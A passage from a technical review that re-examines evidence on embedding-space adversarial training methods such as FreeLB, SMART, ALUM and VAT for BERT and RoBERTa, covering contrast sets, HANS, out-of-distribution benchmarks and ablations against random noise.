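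Contrast consistency, a stricter measure, is the share of groups in which a model gets the original and all of its edited versions right, so this pair scores zero. A model can't be consistent by always giving the same answer, however often that answer is right on the originals.

Combining the two measures reveals what kind of error a model makes. Wang, Ding and colleagues report that standard BERT-base got 92.2% of the original IMDb film reviews right, 89.8% of the edited ones, and both versions in 82.4% of cases. If each review has one edited version with the opposite label, BERT got exactly one of the two right in

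92.2 + 89.8 − 2 × 82.4 = 17.2%

of cases, and both wrong in only 0.4%. With two possible labels, getting exactly one right means giving the same answer twice. Nearly all of BERT's failures on these pairs are therefore failures to change its answer when it should.

### The conflict between invariance and sensitivity

A contrast set tests whether a model changes its answer after a small edit. This could be a problem for embedding-space training, which aims to keep predictions from changing. Zhu and colleagues write that FreeLB promotes "higher invariance in the embedding space". Such training might help a model ignore harmless changes but also make it ignore changes that should alter its answer.

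In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. They describe when preventing one conflicts with preventing the other. Training against fickleness teaches a model to give one answer throughout a region around each input. If distance within that region does not match similarity of meaning, a sentence with the opposite meaning can be closer to the original than a paraphrase is, so a region large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the opposite sentence.

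The regions in embedding-space training are much smaller than that. SMART, ALUM and TAT can move a word's embedding by at most about 0.0003, while the average distance to a nearby word is at least 0.77. Suppose that "satisfying" and "unsatisfying" were 0.77 apart and that a model's probability for "negative" fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 along the line between them. A shift of 0.0003 would change the probability by about 0.0003, and the VAT penalty for that change would be less than one millionth. So a model can change its answer completely between the two words with almost no penalty.

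A direct conflict is more conceivable with FreeLB, which limits the shift on MNLI to 0.2 for the whole input. If the entire shift went into this one word, in exactly the right direction, the probability would fall from 0.9 to about 0.7, which would raise the loss noticeably but leave the answer unchanged. At 0.6, the largest limit in FreeLB's benchmark experiments, such a shift would pass the midpoint between the two words. If both reviews were in the training set, the model would then be trained to answer both "negative" and "positive" at some of the same points. In practice, FreeLB spreads its shift over many words, so such conflicts should be rare.

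Outside these regions, the training might still affect a model indirectly by making its predictions smoother overall. FreeLB, VAT and TAT all improved scores on HANS, which is a reason to doubt that this makes models much more obstinate. The two premises about the judge and the actor contain the same words in a different order but need different answers, so HANS also penalises a model for giving the same answer when a small change requires a different one.

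### FreeLB on contrast sets

The direct evidence comes from Wang, Ding and colleagues, who tested FreeLB on contrast sets for IMDb reviews and SNLI. For comparison, they also tested it on text altered by TextFooler, which replaces important words with close synonyms.

| Model and training | IMDb, altered by TextFooler | IMDb, contrast set | SNLI, altered by TextFooler | SNLI, contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
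| BERT-base, standard | 88.7% | 89.8% | 48.6% | 73.0% |
| BERT-base, FreeLB | 91.9% | 87.7% | 56.1% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base, standard | 93.9% | 93.0% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| RoBERTa-base, FreeLB | 95.2% | 92.6% | 58.1% | 74.6% |

FreeLB improved accuracy on every set of synonym replacements and reduced it on every contrast set, as expected from the conflict. Wang, Ding and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is unsuitable for contrast sets and even harmful. One of their examples is a negative review of a Muppets film that contains much praise for the earlier films. Standard BERT classified it correctly, but BERT trained with FreeLB did not, perhaps because it treated the few negative phrases as noise.

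However, the drops are small, ranging from 0.4 to 2.1 points. If we treat the two models' results as coming from separate samples, the test would need about 1,800 examples for the largest drop to reach two standard errors, and hand-edited sets are often smaller than that. If FreeLB had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all four scores would fall one time in sixteen.

The baseline may also have had an advantage. The contrast scores for standard BERT and RoBERTa are the same as in the paper's main comparison, where Wang, Ding and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the best result on the contrast set itself. If they did not choose the FreeLB models the same way, that difference could account for part of the drop. They also give no consistency scores for FreeLB, so it is unclear whether its extra errors come from failing to change an answer.

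Training that replaces whole words gives better evidence that the conflict is real. Chen and colleagues trained models on MNLI with SAFER, which randomly swaps words for synonyms and so moves the input much further than an embedding shift does. They then attacked the models by replacing words with synonyms, which should leave the answer the same, or by replacing one word with its antonym, which should usually change the answer. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

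| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced adversarial training, triplet version | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the most protection against synonym attacks but made both models more vulnerable to antonym attacks. A2T, a milder form of adversarial training, protected against synonym attacks with almost no change in the success of antonym attacks. Training therefore seems able to add some invariance without this harm, which appears when training adds more. Embedding-space training uses far smaller changes than either method, so it would be unsurprising if it made models only slightly more vulnerable to antonym attacks, or no more vulnerable at all.

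The last row shows that training on both kinds of edit can improve a model in both respects. Chen and colleagues' method pulls the model's representation of a sentence towards that of a version with words replaced by synonyms, and pushes it away from that of a version with words replaced by antonyms. None of the embedding-space methods has a loss term that trains the model to change its answer when the input changes, so any improvement on contrast sets would have to be indirect.

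There appear to be no published results for SMART, ALUM or TAT on contrast sets. There also appear to be none for any of the four methods on PAWS, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. PAWS would be useful because it tests reliance on word overlap in a different task. BERT-base trained on ordinary question pairs scores only 36.0% on PAWS, and minimax training raises this to 53.7%.

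## Text from new domains

HANS and contrast sets target particular weaknesses, but in ordinary use a model is more often given text that comes from an unfamiliar source, such as a hospital or a law firm, and wasn't designed to trick it. Embedding-space training raises accuracy on some unfamiliar text, in one case by 17 points. It also tends to raise in-distribution accuracy, which is measured on new examples from the same source as the training data, and models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually do better on unfamiliar text too. After accounting for this, most of the out-of-distribution (OOD) gains are small or uncertain. The clearest exceptions are cases where the training and test text are similar, such as short and long film reviews.

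### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. To measure it, researchers fine-tune several models in the ordinary way and fit a line relating their OOD accuracy to their in-distribution accuracy. A method adds effective robustness if it moves a model upwards relative to that line.

Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, published enough numbers for an example. They fine-tuned six pretrained models on MNLI and measured average accuracy on seven other NLI datasets, one of which was HANS. They also trained RoBERTa-large with FreeLB and with SMART. A least-squares fit to the six ordinary models gives

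predicted OOD accuracy = 1.2157 × in-distribution accuracy − 44.72

| Model | MNLI | Seven other datasets | Predicted by the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 86.25% | 60.20% | 60.14% | +0.06 |
| XLNet-large | 89.29% | 63.74% | 63.83% | −0.09 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.97% | 64.31% | 64.66% | −0.35 |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.09% | 65.01% | 64.80% | +0.21 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 90.62% | 64.94% | 65.45% | −0.51 |
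| ELECTRA-large | 90.68% | 66.20% | 65.52% | +0.68 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 90.27% | 64.94% | 65.02% | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 90.74% | 63.27% | 65.59% | −2.32 |

Ordinary RoBERTa is 0.35 points below the line and FreeLB is 0.08 below, so FreeLB adds about 0.3 points of effective robustness. That is less than the standard deviation between ordinary RoBERTa runs, which is 0.58 points. SMART raised MNLI accuracy by 0.8 points, which should have raised accuracy on the other datasets by about 0.9 points. Instead, accuracy on those datasets fell by 1.0 points, an effective loss of 2.0 points.

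The line is only a rough guide, because BERT is far below the other five models and largely determines the slope. The averages also depend heavily on individual datasets. In one of them, QNLI, the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question, which is an odd test for a model trained to compare statements. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 60.4% on it, FreeLB 55.2% and SMART 54.0%. Without QNLI, SMART almost matches ordinary training and FreeLB is 1.6 points ahead of it. With QNLI but without HANS, FreeLB leads by only 0.1 points. Kim and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs, but the rounding of their calibration results suggests that FreeLB and SMART had only two runs on MNLI.

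Sentiment analysis gives a similar result. RoBERTa was trained on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, and tested on five other datasets. Its average accuracy was 91.8% with ordinary training, 91.9% with FreeLB and 91.5% with SMART. One of the five, c-IMDb, is much like a contrast set, because people revised its film reviews to reverse their sentiment. Accuracy on it fell from 91.8% with ordinary training to 91.3% with FreeLB and 90.5% with SMART. This adds a little to the evidence that embedding-space adversarial training can make a model worse at changing its answer when the correct answer changes.

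Kim and colleagues also applied a simple one-step version of embedding-space training to all six pretrained models. On average, MNLI accuracy rose by 0.2 points and accuracy on the seven other datasets did not change. For sentiment, the average gains were 0.4 points in distribution and 0.5 out of distribution, and nearly all of the latter came from ALBERT.

### From MNLI to medical notes

Pereira and colleagues report much larger gains for TAT on one dataset. They tested the MNLI-trained models from their HANS comparison, without further training, on SNLI, SciTail and the medical text of MedNLI.

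| Training | MNLI, familiar genres | SNLI | SciTail | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 80.1% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
| FreeLB | 85.4% | 80.5% | 78.6% | 56.8% |
| VAT | 85.5% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| TAT | 86.2% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 60.6% |

TAT gains 0.9 points on SNLI and 1.5 on SciTail, less than the 1.7 it gains on MNLI. FreeLB and VAT gain slightly less on SNLI than on MNLI, and slightly more on SciTail. These two tests therefore give little evidence of effective robustness.

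TAT gains 17.4 points on MedNLI. The test has about 1,400 examples, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too small for sampling error to explain the gain. Most of the improvement does not depend on targeting, since the untargeted methods FreeLB and VAT gain 13.6 and 14.9 points.

None of these methods can teach the model medicine, because all four models learned from the same MNLI pairs. If the gain is real, standard BERT already had most of the knowledge it needed to score about 60% and failed to use it. One possible reason is a preference for one label. On MNLI, standard BERT too often calls a pair neutral, and unfamiliar medical terms might strengthen that habit. MedNLI's three labels are equally common, so always answering "neutral" would score about 33%. Suppose a model gave that answer by default on 64% of the pairs and was right on 60.6% of the rest. Its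 overall score would be

0.64 × 33.3 + 0.36 × 60.6 ≈ 43.1%

which is almost exactly the standard model's score. Training that made the model less likely to fall back on "neutral" could then raise its accuracy a great deal. Counts of each kind of error on MedNLI would test this explanation, but Pereira and colleagues published such counts only for MNLI.

The baseline may also be unusually low. It is only ten points above guessing, although the same training gives 77% to 80% on the other two datasets. Pereira and colleagues don't report how much MedNLI scores vary between runs, and near-identical BERT models can differ greatly on unfamiliar tests, as they do on HANS. The simplest check would be to compare the 43.2% baseline with the scores of other BERT-base models trained on MNLI. If those models typically scored in the fifties, most of the apparent gain would disappear.

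### SMART and the unfamiliar genres of MNLI

Jiang and colleagues claim that SMART eases domain shift, citing results on MNLI's two development sets, one with genres from the training data (matched) and one with new genres (mismatched). BERT-base scored 84.5% on the matched set and 84.4% on the mismatched set. With SMART, it scored 85.6% and 86.0%. RoBERTa with SMART also scored slightly higher on the mismatched set (91.3%) than on the matched set (91.1%).

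This is weak evidence, because ordinary BERT scored only 0.1 points lower on the unfamiliar genres, so there was almost no domain shift to overcome. When a model scores higher on unfamiliar genres than on familiar ones, the unfamiliar examples are probably slightly easier. The familiar genres also had the higher score on the official test sets, where the order reversed and RoBERTa with SMART scored 91.0% on familiar genres and 90.8% on unfamiliar ones.

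The more relevant figure is the difference between SMART's gains on unfamiliar genres (1.6 points) and familiar ones (1.1 points). Each set has just under 10,000 examples, so this half-point difference could be due to chance. Most other results also show a slightly larger gain on unfamiliar genres, however. In the runs by Kim and colleagues, SMART gained 0.9 points on unfamiliar genres and 0.6 on familiar ones, and FreeLB gained 0.4 and 0.2. In the TAT comparison, FreeLB and VAT also gained slightly more on unfamiliar genres, while TAT gained slightly less (1.5 points against 1.7). That comparison uses the same baseline scores as SMART's, so the two are not independent. SMART may well help more on unfamiliar genres, but only by a few tenths of a point.

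Jiang and colleagues describe their tests of SMART on small samples of SNLI and SciTail as domain adaptation. The models train on examples from the target dataset, so the tests do not measure transfer to unseen domains. The SMART models also start from MT-DNN, the BERT model already trained on several tasks. With 23 SciTail examples, ordinary BERT scored 51.2%, MT-DNN 81.9% and MT-DNN with SMART 82.3%, so nearly all of the improvement over BERT came from training on the other tasks first.

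### A harder benchmark

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier OOD tests were often too easy or too similar to the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three OOD datasets. They chose OOD datasets that came from different sources, differed in meaning from the training data and caused large drops in accuracy. A 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describes BOSS as a notable attempt at a more challenging and complete test.

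Yuan and colleagues compared FreeLB and four other methods with ordinary fine-tuning. They used DeBERTa to find names in text and T5 for the other tasks. They describe both as the base versions, but the sentiment scores for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those they report elsewhere for T5-large. The table shows how many points FreeLB gained or lost.

| Task | In-distribution change | Changes on the three OOD datasets | Average OOD change |
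|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.5 | Adversarial sentences +0.6, tweets −2.0, film reviews +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Toxic language | −1.5 | Automatically attacked comments +6.1, tweets −1.6, machine-written text −0.9 | +1.2 |
| NLI | +0.4 | ANLI −0.1, contracts +3.9, machine-written pairs +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Finding names | +0.2 | News −2.4, legal text +2.8, social media +2.3 | +0.9 |
| Answering questions | +0.4 | Adversarial questions −0.1, news +1.3, search results +2.1 | +1.1 |

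FreeLB improved nine of the fifteen OOD scores, with an average gain of 0.9 points. The changes vary so much between datasets that this average is only about one and a half standard errors above zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods significantly improves on ordinary fine-tuning, though they rate FreeLB the most effective.

The average OOD gain is larger than the average in-distribution gain, but this alone doesn't establish effective robustness, because the usual relation between the two kinds of accuracy differs from task to task. Yuan and colleagues measured this relation by varying model size, training length, the number of examples and the number of trainable parameters. OOD accuracy most often rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy, with a slope below one. In question answering, OOD accuracy rises slowly at first and then quickly, so a small in-distribution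 gain late in training can bring a larger OOD gain. FreeLB's results on that task could follow this pattern without any effective robustness.

However, models that do better on ordinary comments do worse on attacked ones, which probably explains FreeLB's largest gain. Yuan and colleagues give two different sets of scores for ordinary fine-tuning on this task and also report results for a larger T5 model.

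| Model | Ordinary comments | Attacked comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, scores in the comparison with large models | 88.63% | 50.67% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, scores in the comparison of methods | 87.15% | 57.47% |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.32% | 60.75% |
| FreeLB | 85.63% | 63.55% |

A line through the first three rows predicts 63.9% for a model with FreeLB's accuracy on ordinary comments, slightly more than FreeLB achieved. This estimate is rough because the line is based on only three points and FreeLB falls just outside their range. Still, the gain of 6.1 points looks like the usual result of doing worse on ordinary comments.

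The second-largest gain, on contracts, is open to the same doubt as the gain on MedNLI. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 37.1% there, and two methods that do not shift embeddings, label smoothing and focal loss, also gained more than two points. Two large models that were not fine-tuned for the task both scored 46.29%, probably because each gave the same answer to every pair. A model can therefore improve on this dataset just by choosing one label more often. Without the contracts and the attacked comments, FreeLB's average OOD gain falls to 0.3 points.

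### Theory and nearby domains

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, offer a theoretical reason to expect OOD gains. They measure the distance between two data distributions by how far examples must move to turn one into the other. In one version, two distributions are within distance r if we can pair their examples so that no pair is more than r apart. If moving the training examples by up to r hardly changes a model's loss, the loss should also stay low on any distribution within distance r of the training distribution.

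Suppose that shifts of up to 2r change the loss by at most ε, averaging the worst change over the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − θ, the gap between the model's training loss and its expected loss on any distribution within distance r is then at most

ε + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 · log(1/θ) ] / n )

Here M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of coordinates in an input, and D is the greatest distance between two inputs, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. Yi and colleagues also prove that adversarial training finds a suitable model under assumptions about the shape of the loss.

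At the limits that SMART, ALUM and TAT use, this guarantee is uninformative about real text. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per coordinate corresponds to r = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is far too small to turn one word into another. With r this small, the second term of the bound also exceeds M for a 40-token input unless the number of training examples has about 300 billion digits. Yi and colleagues note that their results do not apply to distant distributions. The theory suits blurred or noisy images better, and adversarial training had a much larger effect on them, raising average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 57.8% to as much as 73.8%.

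Their experiments on text are nevertheless the best evidence of effective robustness. They fine-tuned BERT-base while shifting its embeddings, limiting either the total length of each shift or its largest coordinate. The table lists the changes for these two versions in that order.

| Training data | Test data | In-distribution changes | Standard OOD accuracy | OOD changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
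| MNLI telephone calls | Letters | +0.2, −0.1 | 82.5% | +1.3, +1.6 |
| MNLI telephone calls | Face-to-face conversations | +0.2, −0.1 | 81.6% | +2.0, +2.0 |
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDb film reviews | 0.0, +0.4 | 90.1% | +1.4, +1.3 |
| IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | +0.5, +0.3 | 87.0% | +1.5, +1.1 |

Out-of-distribution accuracy rises by one to two points, while in-distribution accuracy hardly changes. The usual relation between the two would need a slope of about three or more to explain this, far steeper than the 1.2 in the example from Kim and colleagues. The gain on IMDb is also too large to be sampling error, since IMDb has 25,000 test reviews, but the results include no measure of variation between runs.

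On STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are, OOD scores rose in five of eight comparisons. Yi and colleagues count a narrower gap between in-distribution and OOD scores as success, but the gap can also narrow when both scores fall. When they trained on video captions and tested on image captions, adversarial training that limited the perturbation's largest coordinate narrowed the gap from 14.4 to 13.5 points, but the OOD score fell from 84.1 to 83.1.

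The shifts in these experiments are fairly mild. Yuan and colleagues found that IMDb and SST-2 were one of the most similar pairs of sentiment datasets they examined, scoring 85 on a scale where identical datasets score 100. Amazon product reviews and SST-2, a pair they did include in BOSS, scored 34. Small embedding shifts might help more when the new text resembles the old, as the theory suggests, though its formal guarantee does not cover this case.

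The choice of pretrained model may also matter. When Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and tested it on IMDb, FreeLB gained only 0.4 points and SMART lost 0.3. The two studies differ in other ways, since RoBERTa scored lower on IMDb than BERT-base even without adversarial training. But Yi and colleagues also found that small adversarial shifts in the embeddings change pretrained RoBERTa's internal representations less than BERT's, and BERT's less than an untrained network's. Ordinary pretraining may therefore already provide some of the stability that adversarial training adds, leaving less for FreeLB or SMART to improve in RoBERTa. Repeating Yi and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa and no other changes would test this.

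## Whether the adversarial step itself produces the gain

Embedding-space adversarial training changes several things at once, and only the search for the worst shift in the embeddings is adversarial. ALUM and SMART also train the model for longer than standard training does and penalize unstable predictions, and SMART keeps the model close to its own earlier versions. In the most direct comparison, random noise in place of the search produced about 60% of the gain on ordinary tests and about 40% on adversarial ones. Nobody appears to have run that comparison on ANLI.

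### SMART without its adversarial penalty

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with each of SMART's two devices alone, with both and with neither.

| BERT-base with | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
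| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 |

On RTE, SMART gains 7.7 points, and 7.3 of them remain without the adversarial penalty. The penalty is also effective without the proximal term, producing the full gain. Standard fine-tuning overfits badly with only 2,500 training examples, and either the penalty or the proximal term seems enough to prevent this. RTE's development set has 277 examples, so the difference between 71.2 for full SMART and 70.8 without the penalty is a single answer.

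On MNLI, which has about 393,000 training examples, the adversarial penalty raises the score by 0.9 points, to 85.4%, and the proximal term raises it by 0.3, to 84.8%. Only the 85.4% is higher than all 100 of the ordinary BERT-base runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen. The proximal term slows the model's updates, which probably helps less with this much data. The adversarial penalty may still help because it also constrains how the model treats inputs that lie between the training examples.

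SMART also improves RTE scores much less when the model has been trained on related tasks. MT-DNN, the BERT model trained on several tasks, scores 79.1% on RTE without SMART and 80.2% with it, a gain of 1.1 points, compared with 7.7 points without the multi-task training. On MNLI, SMART raises MT-DNN's score from 85.3% to 85.7%.

Jiang and colleagues report no such ablation on ANLI. ANLI's training set is much closer in size to MNLI's than to RTE's, so the adversarial penalty may well account for most of SMART's gain of about two points. But the ablation removes the whole penalty, so it cannot show whether the penalty needs the worst shift or would work with any small shift.

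### ALUM against longer pretraining

Liu and colleagues pretrained a standard BERT-base for 1.6 million steps to match ALUM's training time. On SQuAD, the F1 score rose from 88.5 to 89.6 with longer training and to 90.8 with ALUM, so longer training alone accounts for nearly half of ALUM's apparent gain. It accounts for 35% of the gain on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that have no answer in the passage, and 38% on the familiar genres of MNLI. The share is smaller on HellaSwag, where the score rose from 39.5% to 40.3% with longer training and to 44.0% with ALUM. Longer training accounts for 18% of the gain there and 15% on the ANLI test.

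The timing also suggests that the penalty produces the gain. ALUM moves ahead on MNLI once the penalty starts halfway through pretraining, and the gap widens as training continues.

For RoBERTa-large, the control was 100,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining, which changed accuracy from 90.2% to 90.3% on MNLI and from 96.4% to 96.3% on SST-2, while ALUM reached 90.9% and 96.6%. The control matches ALUM in steps but not in training time, because an adversarial step takes about twice as long. Doubling the extra ordinary steps would probably not have changed the result, since they had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues did not report this control on ANLI. They also did not report results for a BERT model trained for longer on finding names in biomedical text, where they found gains of 0.8 to 2.3 points.

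These controls make it unlikely that ALUM's gains come only from extra pretraining. They don't separate the effect of the adversarial search from that of the penalty, because no control model was pretrained with the same penalty on random shifts.

### What random and worst-case shifts penalise

A short calculation shows how the two kinds of shift are related. Let J be the Jacobian of the model, a table that records how fast each predicted probability changes as each coordinate of the embeddings moves. For a small shift δ,

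f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

The predicted probabilities always sum to 1, so the changes in Jδ sum to zero and the first-order part of the KL divergence cancels. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ · Σ (Jδ)ₖ² / fₖ = ½ · δᵀGδ, where G = Jᵀ · diag(1/f) · J

with the sum over the labels k. Now compare shifts of the same length r in d dimensions:

- average over random directions: (r² / 2d) · trace(G)
- worst direction: (r² / 2) · λ(G)

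Here λ(G) is the largest eigenvalue of G and the trace is the sum of all its eigenvalues. Both penalties shrink when the Jacobian shrinks, so both make the model less sensitive to its input.

The worst-case and random penalties also measure nearly the same thing. NLI has three labels whose probabilities sum to 1, so G has at most two eigenvalues above zero, and its trace is between one and two times its largest eigenvalue. The penalties differ mainly in strength, because nearly all of a random shift goes in directions that do not affect the prediction. A 40-token input to BERT-base has 30,720 coordinates, so the worst-case penalty is about 15,000 to 31,000 times as large as the random one.

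This also explains why a single ascent step can be enough. The gradient of the penalty is Gδ, which lies entirely within the one or two directions that matter, so one step from a random start moves the perturbation along them.

When adversarial and random shifts to the embeddings are equally long and the penalty weights are similar, the adversarial model gets a much stronger penalty as well as a better-chosen direction. Random noise would have to be roughly 120 to 175 times longer to produce an equally strong penalty. A fair test of whether searching for the direction helps would tune the size of the noise over a range that wide.

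### How much the search adds

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods directly in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned BERT-base with random noise and VAT, both using shifts of length 10⁻³ for each token, and with Jacobian regularisation, which uses no noise and penalises the sum of the squared entries of J. For random noise and VAT, they measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, squared Hellinger distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the table averages over the three.

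| Test | Standard | Jacobian | Random noise | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions (OOD) | 57.1 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
| IMDb, long film reviews (OOD) | 87.7 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent | 54.0 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
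| Adversarial SQuAD, AddOneSent | 64.8 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| HANS | 58.4 | 62.6 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

On the four in-distribution tests, random noise improves scores by 0.9 points on average and VAT by 1.6. On the three adversarial tests, random noise improves them by 2.4 points and VAT by 5.4. The adversarial search helps most on HANS, where VAT beats random noise by 4.7 points, and on AddSent, where it leads by 3.4. VAT's larger lead on the adversarial tests is the best evidence that the adversarial step matters, and it is what we would expect if the step makes models more resistant to adversaries. Cheng and colleagues chose their settings by in-distribution accuracy, so they did not tune VAT to the adversarial tests.

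Part of the advantage may still come from a stronger penalty. Jacobian regularisation has no adversary, yet it gains 4.2 points on HANS, twice as much as random noise, and nearly matches VAT on biomedical questions. It measures the model's sensitivity exactly, whereas random noise samples it with shifts that mostly miss the sensitive directions. But Jacobian regularisation does worse than standard training on SQuAD 2.0 and SST-2. Cheng and colleagues think random noise and VAT do better because their KL penalty divides by the predicted probabilities and so accounts for the model's confidence, which Jacobian regularisation does not do.

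The HANS result is also uncertain because HANS scores vary so much between runs. If each score comes from one run, and runs vary as much as McCoy, Min and Linzen found, VAT's 4.7-point lead over random noise is about 1.9 to 2.7 standard errors. The lead disappears when the models train with only half of the labels. Random noise then averages 53.0% on HANS, VAT 52.9% and standard training 51.5%, but all three are so close to guessing that a difference would be hard to see.

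On Adversarial SQuAD, VAT closes 12% of the gap to a perfect score on AddSent and 11% on AddOneSent, about the same as the 14% it closes on ordinary SQuAD. Random noise closes 5%, 8% and 10% of the gap on these tests, respectively. Searching for adversarial perturbations therefore makes the improvement on distracting sentences about as large as the improvement on ordinary questions, but no larger. HANS is the exception, since VAT closes 16% of the gap there and 6% on MNLI, its ordinary counterpart.

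Random noise scores 1.1 points higher than VAT on IMDb. VAT loses 0.2 points on average here, whereas Yi and colleagues gained 1.3 to 1.4 points on IMDb from adversarial training on the same SST-2 reviews. Even the better-supported gains on unfamiliar text therefore seem to depend on the version of adversarial training.

Zhu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the shift doesn't have to be the worst available. FreeLB trains partly on its random starting point, yet it scored higher than ordinary projected gradient training on all eight of their RoBERTa-large tasks, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Its advantage could also come from using each example several times per update.

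In their measurements, a smoother loss also did not always come with a higher score. Ordinary projected gradient training made the loss less stable around CoLA examples, but that model scored 70.8, compared with 69.9 for the standard model. FreeLB made the loss more stable on MRPC, but its model scored 91.2, compared with 91.7 for the standard model. Each score comes from a single model on a small task, so the differences may be due to chance.

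### Does the choice of divergence matter?

VAT's HANS score depends on how it measures the change in predictions. The score is 67.7% with KL divergence, 64.6% with Jensen–Shannon and 63.2% with squared Hellinger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an asymmetric measure such as KL may be better at stopping a model from learning shortcuts.

A more recent analysis makes this unlikely for shifts as small as theirs. All three measures are f-divergences, a family that compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, build on a classical result that every smooth f-divergence reduces to the same expression when two distributions are close. If the probabilities change by a small amount εₖ, the divergence is approximately

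(c/2) · Σ εₖ² / fₖ

and only the constant c depends on the choice of divergence. It is 1 for KL and ¼ for Jensen–Shannon.

The asymmetry of KL disappears in this limit. If predicted probabilities change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.000314 in one direction and 0.000318 in the other. Replacing KL with Jensen–Shannon is then the same as dividing the penalty's weight by four, and Cheng and colleagues had already tried weights of 1, 4 and 10. The 4.5-point spread on HANS more likely comes from differences in penalty strength or from variation between runs.

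Jamoussi and Kountouris tested the effect of c on four image datasets, with nine training runs per setting. They hid a random 2% of each input and penalised the resulting change in the prediction, using a family of divergences that varies with c. Accuracy was generally best near the largest c. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, this mainly shows that a stronger penalty helped within the range they tried, even without adversarial search.

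In a separate experiment on one of the datasets, models trained with the penalty also reached flatter minima on average, though the three runs per setting varied widely. Pereira and colleagues found a flatter minimum after TAT, but these results suggest that random perturbations can have a similar effect. It is unknown whether this effect carries over from images to text.

### Random noise and a stronger baseline

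R3F, the random-noise method from Aghajanyan and colleagues, adds noise with a standard deviation or limit of 10⁻⁵ per coordinate. Their variant R4F also rescales the network's final classifier so that it cannot amplify changes in the representation it receives. They ran both on RoBERTa-large and added a stronger baseline that fine-tunes for longer and uses bias correction, which keeps the optimiser's first updates from being too large. The table gives the median of ten runs.

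| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | QQP | RTE | QNLI | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.2 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 84.4 | 66.2 | 96.4 |
| Stronger baseline | 90.8 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 68.4 | 96.9 |
| SMART | 90.85 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 83.9 | 69.4 | 96.6 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 96.2 |
| R4F | 90.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 90.1 | 70.1 | 96.8 |

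SMART's published gain on MNLI was 0.9 points over the usual RoBERTa score, but its median is only 0.05 points above the stronger baseline. The best of ten runs scored 91.0% for the baseline and 91.1% for SMART. This adds to the doubt about ANLI's RoBERTa baseline, which came from another team.

SMART's score on MRPC looks unusually low, since its published result was 89.2%. On the other six tasks, the average is 88.0 for the stronger baseline, 88.8 for SMART and 88.9 for R3F, so R3F's random noise does as well overall as SMART's adversarial search. SMART still beats R3F on RTE, by 1.1 points in the median (three answers on a test of 277 examples) and 3.5 points in the best run.

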